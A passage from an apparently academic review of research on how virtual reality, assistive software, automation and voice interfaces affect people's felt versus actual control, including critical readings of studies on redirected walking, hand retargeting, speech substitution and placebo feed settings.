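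People can still notice some changes below the detection threshold. If participants either detect a change or guess, a score of 75% means that they detect it on half of the trials and guess correctly on half of the rest. Steinicke's figures are also averages from about a dozen people per experiment, two of whom co-wrote the study. However, participants were concentrating on finding the manipulation, and people are quite good at this when they have nothing else to do, according to the University of Hamburg's project summary, *Detection Thresholds for Redirected Walking*. Coles and colleagues cite evidence that larger changes can go unnoticed during a demanding mental task, and that changes are harder to detect when introduced gradually or during a blink.

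### Redirected hands

*Haptic retargeting* applies the idea to touch. Suppose a real wooden block lies on a table, and the headset shows a virtual block four centimetres to its left. As the user reaches for the virtual block, the software gradually shifts her virtual hand to the left of her real one. She sees the hand drifting too far left and corrects to the right. Her real fingers close on the wooden block as her virtual fingers reach the virtual one. By changing the shift, the software can make one wooden block stand in for several virtual ones.

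Zenner and Krüger (2019), in *Estimating Detection Thresholds for Desktop-Scale Hand Redirection in Virtual Reality*, tested 12 people who knew exactly how the technique worked and whose main task was to detect it. The virtual hand could be off by up to 4.5 degrees left, right, up or down before people reliably noticed. On a reach of 50 centimetres, that is about four centimetres. The software could also make people reach about 14% further, or 6% less far, than they appeared to.

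Other experiments give very different limits. In one cited by Zenner and Krüger, people playing a game did not notice a slowly growing offset until it reached about 19 degrees. In another, the limit was almost 50 degrees for a finger sliding along a real object. Feick, Regitz and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Noticeable Hand Redirection in Virtual Reality using Physiological and Interaction Data*, conclude that no absolute threshold exists. Their participants adapted quickly to large offsets, and what they noticed depended mainly on their recent experience. Published thresholds are therefore better read as results for particular tasks than as fixed limits of human perception.

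Haptic retargeting also shows that presence can increase even when virtual movements match real ones less closely. *Haptic Retargeting* (Azmandian, Hancock and colleagues, 2016) found that all its versions of the technique produced more presence than controlling virtual objects with a hand-held wand. The users probably felt more present because they were touching something solid. The hidden shift between real and virtual movement made that possible with only one prop, but the comparison with a wand can't show whether the shift itself contributed to presence.

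Whether users have lost functional control depends on the outcome being considered. A user reaching for a virtual block still picks up the one she wanted, and a walker still reaches the virtual street corner she was heading for. For those outcomes, ΔP may be close to its maximum. But both have lost control over where their real hand or body ends up. For most users, this matters only when the room contains something they don't want to touch or walk into.

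### Does realism help to hide the change?

The evidence doesn't show that steering becomes harder to notice, and therefore riskier, as graphics improve. *Look at That Distractor* (2025), a paper on redirected walking, cites an experiment with real 360-degree video in which the undetected range for forward movement was 0.94 to 1.10, much narrower than Steinicke's 0.86 to 1.26. The paper takes this as a sign that higher fidelity makes people more sensitive to the change. A real scene contains familiar sizes and distances that can help people notice a false movement. But the video experiment involved operating a remote camera, so differences other than realism could also explain the gap.

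Comparisons within a single study are more informative and mostly show no effect of appearance. Coles and colleagues report that detection thresholds were similar in natural and urban scenes and that giving users virtual feet made no significant difference. *Rewiring Perceived Doability in VR* (2026), which proposes using hand redirection to support people practising a skill, cites an experiment in which a more complete avatar strengthened embodiment but barely changed the detection threshold. It adds that a more believable body may still affect how users interpret their success and effort when the redirection is too small to notice.

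Immersion has a clearer effect. In a 2019 experiment by Williams and Peck, people with a 40-degree field of view failed to detect rotation gains between 0.68 and 1.22. Widening the view to 110 degrees raised the upper limit to 1.44. The wider view therefore made people easier to turn without their knowledge, perhaps because it provides a stronger visual signal of motion that can override the body's own signals.

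Coles and colleagues also cite work by Nguyen and colleagues in which people with a stronger sense of agency were more likely to detect that their path had been bent. This is some evidence against the view that feeling in control makes people less watchful. People who pay close attention to how well the results match their movements may both feel more agency and notice more errors. The finding is a correlation and concerns only curved walking.

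### Words that people did not say

Redirection alters a movement that the person is already making. In 2014, Domna Banakou and Mel Slater tested whether people would claim an action as their own when they had not begun it. Their 44 participants wore a headset and saw a life-sized virtual body in place of their own when they looked down or into a virtual mirror. The body's movements matched those of half the participants but not those of the other half. The virtual body then spoke, with matching lip movements, while the participants stayed silent.

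People whose virtual body had moved with them tended to attribute its speech to themselves. When they later spoke aloud, their pitch had shifted towards that of the virtual voice. A vibration on the throat, timed to the words, added to the effect. The illusion depended on the earlier match between real and virtual movement, so a lifelike body that spoke was not enough to produce it.

Wegner's priority condition requires an intention to speak, but these participants had formed none. Banakou and Slater argue that ownership of the body makes up for the missing intention, because people who accept a body as theirs tend to accept what it does. They tested this in *Embodiment in a virtual body that speaks produces agency over the speaking* (2017) with 36 people who did not move, this time creating the sense of ownership by matching touches on the real body to touches seen on the virtual one. According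 to the summary in *We Wait*, a study of an immersive news scene, participants again felt agency over the virtual body, but their later speech did not change. The shift in pitch therefore seems to require matched movement, while matched touch can be enough to produce the feeling of agency.

Even so, these people knew that they were in a virtual-reality experiment and that their mouths had been closed. A questionnaire answer such as "it felt as if I was speaking" describes a feeling, but does not show that anyone would have insisted afterwards that the words were theirs.

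In *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014) came closer to testing belief. 78 Swedish speakers took a 250-word version of the Stroop colour-naming test while hearing their own voices through sound-blocking headphones. The experimenter secretly recorded them saying "grey" (*grå*) and "green" (*grön*). On four later trials, when a speaker said one of these words, the headphones played the recording of the other. The question "What did you say?" then appeared on the screen.

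Participants detected 32% of the swaps when the substituted word began within 5 to 20 milliseconds of the real one, counting even vague suspicions voiced after the experimenters had revealed the trick. Outside that window, the detection rate was about 56% (35 of 63 trials), based on the published counts.

Lind and colleagues report that speakers accepted the false word as their own in 85% of the swaps they did not detect. They reached this figure by adding up three types of response:

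| What the speaker did after an undetected swap | Trials |
|---|---|
| Reported having said the false word | 35 |
| Corrected themselves at once, as if they had made a mistake | 15 |
| Gave the right word, but later explained that they had been correcting a mistake | 27 |
| Gave the right word, with no clear evidence either way | 14 |

The 27 trials in the third row are based on what speakers said in an interview after the test, when the experimenters asked them about errors and anything strange. Without those trials, the figure falls to 55%. If the detected swaps are counted as well, speakers accepted the false word in half of all the trials analysed (77 of 155). The analysis also excludes every trial after a speaker's first detection, because the speaker was suspicious by then, so the results describe people who have no reason to suspect anything.

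The substitution worked partly because it was plausible. *Grå* and *grön* sound alike, and naming the written word instead of its colour is the typical mistake in a Stroop test. Lind and colleagues expect that speakers would reject a word that made no sense in context, such as "mat" when naming a picture of a cat. They also suggest, but did not test, that people might be easier to fool in ordinary conversation because speakers have no correct answer to check against.

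The experimenters changed only what people heard when they spoke. Speakers still had full control over what they said, but could no longer hear it accurately. Since people appear to rely on hearing themselves to know what they have said, a system that altered what they heard could lead them to take responsibility for someone else's words.

### Movements that a machine begins

Electrical muscle stimulation can move a person's finger whether or not they want it to. Electrodes on the forearm pass a small current into a muscle, making it contract. People ordinarily feel such a movement as something done to them.

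In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) looked for a time at which a machine could stimulate a person's muscle to speed up a movement while the person still felt they had made it. Participants responded as fast as they could to a signal on a screen, and the machine stimulated the muscle at different times before they would have moved on their own. Very early stimulation produced the fastest responses, but people no longer felt that they had made them. Stimulation 160 milliseconds after the signal was a workable compromise, making people about 80 milliseconds faster than they were unaided while they still largely felt that they had started the movement. In a second experiment, this timing produced a significantly stronger sense of agency than the earlier stimulation that such devices normally use.

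Eighty milliseconds is modest help, and participants kept their feeling of agency under favourable conditions. They had already decided to respond, and the machine produced the response they were preparing. Their intention came first and matched the result, so two of Wegner's three conditions still held. But if a participant had changed her mind at the last moment, the current would have moved her finger anyway. The task could not show this loss of control because participants always wanted to respond.

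In *Whose Touch Is This?*, Tajima, Nishida and colleagues (2022) studied cases in which a machine's action differs from what the user would have done. Because no device can perfectly predict what a user is about to touch, it will sometimes force her into a touch she did not intend and sometimes help her make a correct one she would have missed. They compared these situations experimentally and describe the result as a trade-off between how much the machine assists and how much agency the user feels. Help that changes the outcome puts that feeling at risk. A designer can preserve it by having the machine act late and only when its action matches the user's, but then the machine adds little except speed.

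When computer assistance involves bodily movement, users therefore have some protection that they may lack with other kinds of assistance. They can feel in their muscles and joints when a finger moves the wrong way.

### Misuse and shared goals

In *The Dark Side of Perceptual Manipulations in Virtual Reality*, Tseng, Bonnail and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have published methods for moving people without their knowledge but paid little attention to how others might misuse them. In design workshops, they collected possible attacks and sorted them into two groups. In "puppetry", the attacker controls how part of the user's body moves, for instance by steering a walker towards a staircase. In "mismatching", the attacker exploits a difference between a virtual object and the real one, so that a user might sit down on a virtual chair with nothing beneath it. They also built two applications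 to show how easily someone could use existing techniques to cause physical harm.

Casey, Baggili and Yarramreddy had gone further in an earlier demonstration, *Immersive Virtual Reality Attacks and the Human Joystick*. They exploited weaknesses in commercial virtual-reality software to move people wearing headsets to a physical location the attackers chose, without the wearers' knowledge.

Defenders of redirection reply that it usually serves goals the user shares. She wants to walk through a large virtual city without hitting a wall, and natural walking gives a stronger sense of presence than a joystick. When subtle steering can't prevent a collision, most systems give her an explicit instruction to stop and turn around. *Rewiring Perceived Doability in VR* likewise proposes hand redirection for the user's benefit, and recommends giving users control over it and withdrawing it as they improve.

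This is a good defence of the technique, but a weaker defence of keeping it secret. The steering software needs a target, which in the simplest systems is the centre of the room. If someone changed only the target, to the top of the stairs, the walker would still see the same straight street. Even if she agrees with the usual target, she can't check whether the software is still using it.

Redirection can also work when users know about it. Zenner and Krüger's participants knew how it worked and were looking for it, yet they still missed small offsets. Coles and colleagues cite three studies in which users accepted changes they could plainly detect. A developer who shares the user's goals could therefore tell her about the steering and lose little.

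Personalised steering would be harder to notice. Feick, Regitz and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Limits*, recorded the movements, gaze and brain activity of 18 people while shifting their virtual hands away from their real ones. The measurements could distinguish offsets at or above a person's own threshold for noticing from no offset. A developer could use such signals to keep redirection comfortable, but an attacker could use them to keep it just below what a particular person would notice.

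### Glasses that edit the view

Augmented-reality devices can influence people's actions by changing what they see before they decide what to do. They can cover a real sign with a different one, or paint over an object to make it seem to disappear. Researchers call the second technique *diminished reality*. Such changes are easier in headsets that show the room through cameras, because the software can alter any part of the picture. Transparent glasses mainly add light to the view, so they can cover something with a bright image more easily than they can erase it.

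Cheng, Tian and colleagues tested three attacks of this kind on 21 people in 2023, aimed at what participants saw, what they heard and their awareness of their surroundings. The attacks affected performance on simple tasks, and some effects carried over into later trials without an attack. Xiu and Gorlatova (2025) classified ways in which virtual content can change the meaning of a real scene, for example by altering the words on a sign, and built software to detect them. Little research has examined whether wearers would notice such changes during a normal day.

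Some edits would probably be harder to notice than redirected walking. A walker also senses her direction through her legs and balance organs, so she notices the steering if it conflicts enough with what she sees. If glasses remove a sign from a shop window, the wearer has no other sense that can detect the change. She would have to take the glasses off, or talk to someone who wasn't wearing them. She would correctly feel in full control of her movements, even though someone else had chosen the options she was moving between.

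Detection thresholds can't provide evidence for that kind of influence, because they concern actions lasting a few seconds in settings that researchers set up so a mismatch could occur. Steinicke's participants walked seven virtual metres at a time, and Lind's heard at most four false words in ten minutes. How often people meet undisclosed changes outside the laboratory depends on what companies put into their products, and someone would have to inspect the software to find out.

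## When a system helps, do people still know how much they control?

At an ordinary screen, people lack the bodily signals that can reveal a bent path or a moved finger. If a program corrects a user's aim or drops a mistaken keystroke, she must judge her own contribution mostly from what she sees on the screen. Screens also make it easier for researchers to vary how much influence a person's commands have separately from how well the task goes.

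People generally report less control when they can see a machine doing steps they used to do themselves. But when the help is harder to see and improves the result, they often report at least as much control as before.

### A tap on the arm and a pull on the mouse

Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012), in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions*, varied first the input device and then the amount of help. In the first experiment, people pressed a key or tapped their own forearm, where a small microphone picked up the vibration. Either action produced a beep 250 milliseconds later. Among the 18 people analysed, total binding on the Libet clock averaged 109 milliseconds for the skin and 43 for the key, and 15 of them showed more binding with the skin. Bergström and colleagues later found a smaller difference in the same direction (42 milliseconds, compared with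 67).

On this measure, felt control more than doubled, but tapping the skin gave people no more functional control over the beep than pressing the key. The microphone detected more than 95% of gentle taps, so it was probably slightly less reliable than the key. Limerick and colleagues suggest that sensation from the tapped arm may serve as an extra cue.

In the second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse pointer from the centre of the screen to whichever of two targets they liked and clicked on it. Each time they moved the mouse, the software also shifted the pointer towards the nearer target. They then estimated the delay between their click and a beep. A longer estimate means less binding.

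| Help | What the software did | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left the pointer alone | −17 ms |
| Mild | Pulled a moving pointer weakly | −16 ms |
| Medium | Pulled a moving pointer more strongly | +10 ms |
| Strong | Carried the pointer to a target even if the person stopped moving the mouse | +5 ms |

Binding held up under mild help but dropped significantly under medium help. People's comments suggest they noticed even the mild help. Coyle and colleagues infer that there may be a tipping point, up to which a computer can help without reducing the user's sense of agency. The data are rather thin for that, because four noisy averages aren't enough to distinguish a sudden drop from a gradual decline. The drop under medium help was 26 milliseconds, while the standard deviations ranged from 71 to 86, and binding was no weaker under strong help than under medium help.

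The software in this task almost always steered people to the target they wanted, so ΔP for reaching the chosen target stayed close to 1 at every level of help. People also always made the click that set off the beep. They lost control of only part of the movement between choosing a target and clicking, yet binding fell. Strong help would probably also have made it harder to switch targets partway, but the task did not test this.

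### Handing over the flight

*Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues, 2012) used a task closer to real work. The 13 participants came from the French aerospace lab but had no particular expertise in flying. They watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another plane appeared in its path. Avoiding a collision took three steps: choosing a new heading, setting it with a scroll wheel, and pressing a button to carry it out. In different blocks of trials, the autopilot took over none of these steps, the first, the first two, or all three.

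After each manoeuvre, a message reported whether it had resolved the conflict, and participants estimated the delay between the button press and the message. With each additional step that the autopilot took over, participants estimated longer delays and gave lower ratings of how much they had caused the manoeuvre. The two measures correlated strongly within each person, at −0.84 on average.

Here felt control followed functional control. Someone who only pressed the button could still decide whether the plane turned, but no longer where. The match between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because participants knew which steps they had performed and could have rated their involvement, from 0 to 3, simply by counting them. Any two quantities that change steadily across four levels will also correlate strongly, whether or not one depends on the other. Under full automation, participants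 pressed nothing and timed the delay from a light and a sound instead, so that level is hard to compare with the others. At the shortest delay, 750 milliseconds, the amount of automation made no significant difference to the estimates.

At the first three levels, however, the participant pressed the same button, and only the steps before the press differed. Berberian and colleagues conclude that choosing an action, preparing it and seeing its result all contribute to the feeling of control. The fall in binding in the pointing experiment fits this conclusion, because the help there also came before the final click.

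*Swarm UIs* (Jobert, Korghlou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from three experiments, which tested nine levels of assistance in interfaces made of many separate modules. More assistance lowered people's sense of agency, however difficult the task was. The modules' predictability mattered only for the techniques that gave the least assistance.

### When software drops the mistakes

Tokyo researchers found the opposite with a simpler task. In *The Sense of Agency during Continuous Action*, Wen, Yamashita and Asama (2015) asked 17 students to steer a moving dot into a square as quickly as possible with the left and right keys. The dot responded after 100, 400 or 700 milliseconds. In half of the trials, the computer carried out every command. In the other half, if the dot was already heading roughly towards the square, the computer ignored any command that would turn it away. The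 researchers did not tell the students about this help, though they warned them that the dot would sometimes respond late or be out of control.

After each trial, participants rated from 1 to 9 how much they had controlled the dot. The dot never turned without a key press, so ΔP for a turn was 1 when the computer obeyed every command. With help, ΔP was the share of commands the computer obeyed.

| Delay | Commands ignored with help | ΔP for a turn with help | Control rating, compared with no help |
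|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 31.5% | 0.69 | No significant difference |
| 400 ms | 43.5% | 0.57 | Higher |
| 700 ms | 50.4% | 0.50 | Higher |

At the longest delay, the computer discarded half of people's commands, and they reported more control. Only one of the 17 people noticed that many commands had no effect when the dot was heading for the square.

Wen and colleagues attribute this to goal-directed inference. People assume that they will do well if they are in control, so when they do well, they conclude that they were in control. They rely on this reasoning most when they have little other evidence. If the dot turns almost at once, a person can match each turn to a key press. If it turns 700 milliseconds later, after she has pressed several more keys, she can't tell which press caused which turn, but she can still see how quickly the dot reached the square. The cue integration account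 predicts the same shift, because a delay makes the link between press and turn a less reliable cue.

However, delay still lowered people's sense of control even when they performed well. They did about as well with help and a 400-millisecond delay as they did unaided with a 100-millisecond delay, but they rated their control lower.

According to Wen and colleagues, the help reduced people's actual control by about 42% on average. That figure is right for control over single turns but not for control over reaching the square quickly. The help only blocked commands and never steered the dot, and a dot that nobody steered kept moving in its original, random direction. So the help made a quick arrival more likely when people pressed keys and left it as unlikely as before when they didn't. The difference between those two probabilities, ΔP, therefore rose. A participant who reported more control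 was wrong about the dot's turns but may have been right about her ability to reach the goal.

She could no longer do anything else. If she had wanted to swing wide of the square, the software would have prevented it. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to try this, so they had no reason to miss being able to.

### When software does the steering

In a later experiment the help did part of the steering. Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021), in *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency*, had people use a joystick to keep a thin bar, the cursor, at the centre of a wider bar that moved unpredictably from side to side. At each moment the software removed a fixed share, *a*, of the person's error:

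cursor shown = (1 − *a*) × person's own position + *a* × target position

With *a* at 0.9, a joystick movement that would normally shift the cursor by ten pixels shifted it by one. With *a* at 1, the joystick had no effect and the cursor followed the target perfectly. In some trials the software instead enlarged the error by 33% or 66%. The researchers did not tell participants about any of this.

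In the first experiment, 30 participants reported more control with 33% automation than with unaided tracking, and no significant difference between 66% automation and unaided tracking. Under full automation, they reported less control than with unaided tracking, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those they gave when the software made their errors 66% larger. A second group of 30 tried higher levels of automation. Their control ratings at 80%, 85% and 90% did not differ significantly from those for unaided tracking, but were lower at 95% and 100%.

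Ueda and colleagues summarise this as a sense of agency that grows with automation until about 90% and then declines. But only the 33% level produced ratings significantly above unaided tracking. The middle of the range looks more like a plateau, though with 30 people per experiment, a modest rise or fall there could have gone undetected. People's ratings of their own performance kept rising all the way to full automation, but above 80% their ratings of control no longer rose with them. This is probably because it had become too obvious that the cursor wasn't following the hand. When people pushed the joystick too far, they saw the cursor stay on target anyway.

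The plateau is striking because this kind of help, unlike Wen's, reduces ΔP for the goal. Suppose a person tracks so badly that the cursor would be 500 pixels from the centre without help. At 90% automation it is 50 pixels off, which could look like success on such a wide target. The cursor stays near the centre whether or not she tracks well, so her skill affects the result much less.

She could have found this out by leaving the joystick alone and watching what happened, but the software hid the cursor whenever someone stopped moving the joystick for more than a second. The researchers added this rule to keep people operating it, and it also removed their only way of seeing how much happens without a command. Helena Matute's participants could have stopped and watched, but they chose not to.

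Ueda and colleagues suggest that an operator may keep her sense of agency with only a small share of the control, while the machine does most of the work. They hope this would help operators stay engaged and take over when automation fails, and they cite the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 as a case where automation may have left people unable to do so. Their experiment gives little support for that hope, because they measured how much control people felt and never switched the automation off suddenly to see whether people could cope. An operator who believes she is steering when a machine makes nine tenths of the correction might be less prepared for a failure than one who knows the machine is doing most of it.

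### Success without better control

In both tracking tasks, help changed the movement on the screen as well as the result. Oishi, Tanaka and Watanabe (2018), in *Feedback of action outcome retrospectively influences sense of agency*, changed little except the result. People steered a delayed dot around obstacles to a target that switched unpredictably between white and blue. Whether a trial counted as a success depended on the target's colour when the dot arrived. Success was therefore a matter of luck, and the steering was almost identical in successful and failed trials. People still reported having had more control over the dot when they succeeded.

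The movement was over before people learned that they had succeeded, so learning this must have changed their judgement of it. A shorter delay also raised their ratings, and the two effects were independent. Wen and colleagues cite a similar finding by Janet Metcalfe and Matthew Greene, whose participants moved a box to catch falling letters. In one version, the computer counted near misses as catches, and this undeserved success raised participants' judgements of control.

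Success may influence binding as well as ratings. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Kumar and Srinivasan in which people aimed at targets with a joystick while software gave them low, medium or full control over the movement. Binding fell as the computer took over more of the movement, as in the autopilot study, but only when people missed the target. If this is right, the choice of measure doesn't fully explain why the autopilot and tracking results conflict.

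Hidden help does not fully explain these results either, since Ueda and colleagues cite work by Inoue, Takeda and Kimura in which people reported more control with help even when they knew about it. Whether people keep acting may matter more. Wen's and Ueda's participants steered throughout, while Berberian's had less to do at each level and nothing to do at the last. People can credit themselves with a success much more easily when they were working towards it than when they only sat and watched.

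### Settings that do nothing

Settings for social media feeds are good candidates for placebo controls, because users have trouble telling whether they work. Suppose a slider raises the share of posts from friends from 30% to 40%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, a user would have to count about 350 posts with the slider down and 350 with it up. She would also have to assume that her friends posted equally often in both periods. Most people move the slider once, look at the next few posts and decide that it worked.

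In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested feed control settings through interviews and an online study with an experimental feed. Viewers were more satisfied with their feed when it had control settings, whether or not the settings worked. When the feed did not match their expectations, users often blamed themselves, with both real and random settings. A user who blames herself will keep adjusting a useless slider, because each time it fails she thinks she has set it wrong.

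In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), including Vaccaro, found a much smaller placebo effect than the original study did. They see this as another objection to using placebo controls in social media, besides the deception, and offer their method as a way to find confounds in such experiments.

Satisfaction also differs from felt control. A viewer may like a feed better because the settings make it look well designed, or because she enjoys adjusting them, without believing that she has changed what it shows. Similarly, a high asking price in Ellen Langer's lottery experiment could reflect attachment to a ticket rather than a belief that it was likelier to win. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* tested that belief directly in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Choosing among equivalent options, such as lottery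 tickets with the same odds, rarely made people feel more likely to get the outcome they wanted. So merely having a choice seems to cause much less misplaced confidence than frequent success does.

A small working control can change how much control people feel they have. In *Am I in Control?* (2026), Monge Roffarello and De Luca changed the TikTok feed so that videos no longer started by themselves. Having to start each video significantly increased users' perceived agency and reduced the distortion in their sense of time. Dividing the feed into pages had subtler effects, though participants liked that change best. A play button gives users real control over whether a video runs but none over which video the recommendation software offers next, so they may feel more in control of the recommendations than they are.

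### Help that does not exist

Researchers have also told people that a machine is helping them when it isn't. In computer games, telling players that an artificial intelligence was adapting to them has made them report being more absorbed, and so have power-ups with no effect. These placebos therefore affect something close to presence, but their effect on how much control players feel they have is harder to establish.

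Some earlier evidence suggests that belief alone can lower binding. Limerick and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Desantis and colleagues in which people showed less binding for their own actions when they believed someone else had caused the result. They also cite an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which people shared a task with a partner behind a screen. When people thought the partner was a computer, binding disappeared even on trials when they knew they had produced the tone themselves.

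Villa, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Whose mind is it anyway?*, asked the same question about thinking. They reanalysed recordings of brain activity from 27 people who had played the Columbia Card Task, a gambling game in which a player turns over cards one at a time and stops winning when she hits a loss card. Each player was told in one condition that a system was monitoring her brain and playing inaudible sounds that would sharpen her visual processing and help her pick better cards. In the other condition, she was told that the system was switched off. No system was ever active, and the researchers had fixed in advance when the loss cards would appear, so the player's skill made no difference in either condition.

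Scalp electrodes recorded slightly stronger brain waves when people believed they had help. Power rose by 0.13 units in the alpha band (8–12 hertz) and 0.15 units in the low beta band (12–15 hertz). Villa and colleagues interpret this as a weaker sense of agency and propose using brain recordings to measure agency continuously.

That interpretation goes well beyond the data. The published questionnaire items cover whether the system made the game easier, more enjoyable and so on, but not how much control people felt, so the brain recordings can't be checked against people's own reports of control. The direction of the effect is also doubtful, because Villa and colleagues themselves cite earlier work linking a *stronger* sense of agency to increased alpha and beta power, which would suggest that imagined help raised agency. Alpha and beta power also change with attention and mental effort,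 and someone who believes that a machine is sharpening her vision may well pay attention differently. Whether a card won or lost changed alpha power by 1.38 units, about ten times as much as the belief in help did.

It is also unclear how much the participants thought the system had helped them. After the experiment, 14 of the 27 said they had fully believed in it and 11 said they had minor suspicions. But their average agreement that it had improved their performance was 4.11 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint of 4, so on average they neither agreed nor disagreed. Villa and colleagues count this as significant agreement because they compare it with 3, which they call the indecisive value. The study shows that a description of AI help can alter brain activity during a game, but it leaves open whether the description alters how much control people feel they have.

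### A small adjustment

Some small controls are real and visible. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied one in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). Their participants earned bonuses for accurate forecasts and could choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. People often reject an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. Participants who could adjust the algorithm's forecasts were considerably more willing to use it, forecast more accurately as a result, and were more satisfied with the process. It made little difference to their willingness whether they could move a forecast by ten points or only two. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, but not necessarily more of it.

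Whether a two-point adjustment gives a user real control depends on how the forecast is used. If she thinks a student will score 75 and the algorithm says 60, she can move the forecast only to 62. Suppose a college admits every applicant with a forecast of at least 70, and the algorithm's forecasts are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Her adjustment can change the decision only for forecasts within two points of 70, or about 4% of applicants. A ten-point limit would raise that to about 20%, giving her five times as much functional control over admissions. Judging by the experiments, she would be about equally willing to use the algorithm under either limit.

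Someone who accepts a small say over a forecast may understand how little she controls. Dietvorst and colleagues told participants exactly how far they could adjust the forecasts, and people may have good reasons to accept such limits. They can still correct a forecast that looks slightly off, and tight limits stop them from spoiling good ones. The study measured choices and satisfaction, which do not show whether anyone overestimated their influence. But designers could misuse the finding. Since people's willingness to use a system hardly depends on the size of the adjustment, a company could win acceptance with a very small one, and users' approval would not show whether they had enough control to correct a serious mistake.

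### What felt control follows

The experiments fall into a rough order according to what people could observe about their own influence.

| Situation | What people could observe | What their response followed |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot takes over steps (Berberian and colleagues) | Which steps they performed | Functional control |
| Joystick at 95% automation or more (Ueda and colleagues) | A cursor that no longer matched their hand | Functional control |
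| Dot ignores mistakes after a long delay (Wen and colleagues) | The result, but not which press caused which turn | Success |
| Target changes colour (Oishi and colleagues) | The same steering, with a good or bad result | Success |
| Feed settings (Vaccaro and colleagues; Hsu and colleagues) | A setting, but no feed to compare | Presence of a control, weakly, and in satisfaction |

Felt control matches functional control best when people can see where their own contribution ends. When they can't, they judge by success. This is often sensible, because controlling something usually improves the result, but it misleads them when the result would have been good anyway. When people can judge neither their influence nor their success, they seem to rely on whether a control is present, though the evidence for this is weaker than for the other two patterns. The assisted pointing experiment does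 not fully fit this order, because binding fell even though people kept control of the result and could see that they had hit their target. Binding may fall when people contribute less physically, even if they would not rate their control any lower, but Coyle and colleagues did not collect ratings of control.

A better test would vary hidden help and success separately, let people withhold their commands on some trials, and ask them to estimate how often the result would have occurred without those commands. None of these studies had people estimate this probability, which is the second term of ΔP.

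## Does speaking to a machine make people feel less in control?

People in those experiments used keys, mice and joysticks. Someone who talks to an assistant does even less of the task herself, and hears a reply that sounds human. If any interface raises social presence while lowering felt control, voice probably does.

The evidence for both effects is mixed. Some experiments suggest that people feel less in control when they speak than when they press a button, but the best-known one doesn't show this. The case that voice can reduce functional control is stronger, because spoken information disappears as soon as it's said.

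Voice doesn't always make software seem more human. Holmberg, Sikström and Riveiro (2025) compared voice and text chatbots and found no reliable difference in how much 62 neurotypical people attributed human qualities to them (anthropomorphism). Another 45 people, who had ADHD, tended to anthropomorphise the voice chatbot less. The researchers think a likely reason for the result is that the voice and text versions took different times to reply. Anthropomorphism isn't quite the same as social presence, but a voice that creates a strong feeling of company would probably raise both.

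### Saying "Go"

*Empirical Evidence for a Diminished Sense of Agency in Speech Interfaces* (Limerick, Moore and Coyle, 2015) provides the best-known evidence on felt control. In the first experiment, 14 people watched a Libet clock and, whenever they were ready, either pressed the enter key or said "Go". A tone followed 500 milliseconds later. The speech recogniser only had to detect "Go" and never made more than four errors in a block of 40 trials, so people had almost as much functional control over the tone by voice as by key.

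The second experiment, with 13 people analysed, changed the timing. The table gives average binding in milliseconds. The p-values come from tests of whether each input produced any binding.

| Experiment and input | Action binding | Outcome binding | Total binding | Standard deviation of total | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: key | 23.00 | 22.57 | 45.56 | 36.47 | under 0.001 |
| 1: voice | 40.12 | 5.78 | 45.90 | 93.80 | 0.10 |
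| 2: key | 47.37 | 47.75 | 94.12 | 176.17 | 0.09 |
| 2: voice | −5.70 | −4.36 | −10.06 | 95.44 | 0.71 |

(The two parts of the third total add up to 95.12, so 94.12 is probably a misprint.)

Limerick and colleagues report that voice significantly reduced the sense of agency in both experiments. In the first, however, total binding averaged 46 milliseconds for voice, very slightly more than for the key. Binding was statistically significant only for the key because scores for voice varied about two and a half times as much. That variation weakens the evidence that binding occurred with voice, but it doesn't show that voice reduced binding.

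Voice produced more action binding than the key did. The researchers point out that it produced little outcome binding, but they measured agency by the total of the two.

The second experiment seems to support their conclusion better because the averages differ by more than 100 milliseconds, but binding for key presses wasn't statistically significant either. Limerick and colleagues call its p-value of 0.086 a trend that a larger sample would probably confirm, which is reasonable because other researchers have often found binding for key presses. But in the first experiment, they treated a p-value of 0.101 for voice as a sign that voice produced no binding.

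To show that voice produces less binding than a key, researchers have to test the difference between the two, and the paper reports no such test. The printed figures allow a rough estimate for the second experiment. If *r* is the correlation between people's scores with the two inputs, the standard deviation of the difference is:

√(176² + 95² − 2 × *r* × 176 × 95)

With no correlation, this comes to about 200 milliseconds, and a difference of 104 milliseconds among 13 people would have a p-value of about 0.1. It would reach the usual 0.05 threshold only with a correlation of at least 0.3 to 0.4. A correlation that high is possible because the same people used both inputs, but the paper doesn't report it. In the first experiment, a difference of a third of a millisecond would not be significant whatever the correlation.

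### When does a spoken word happen?

Saying a word takes longer than pressing a key, so researchers have to decide which moment in the word counts as the action. Limerick and colleagues first chose the end of the word. When people said "Go" with no tone after it, they judged that they had acted 316 milliseconds before that point. Later recordings showed that the word takes about 300 milliseconds to say, so people were apparently reporting when they started speaking.

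Subtracting the baseline removes this error from the binding score, but people still waited about 800 milliseconds for the tone after they felt they had spoken, compared with 500 after a key press. The first experiment therefore compared speech with a longer gap to key presses with a shorter one, and binding is less likely over longer gaps.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the delay before the tone from the start of the word and shortened it to 300 milliseconds. This made the delays more equal, but the tone now sounded at about the moment people finished saying "Go". They had to judge its timing just as their own voice stopped, which they didn't have to do after pressing a key.

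The problem grows with the length of the command. "Move Thursday's meeting to Friday" takes about two seconds to say, so measuring from its start instead of its end changes the measured gap much more than any binding effect in the table.

### Experiments that found binding for speech

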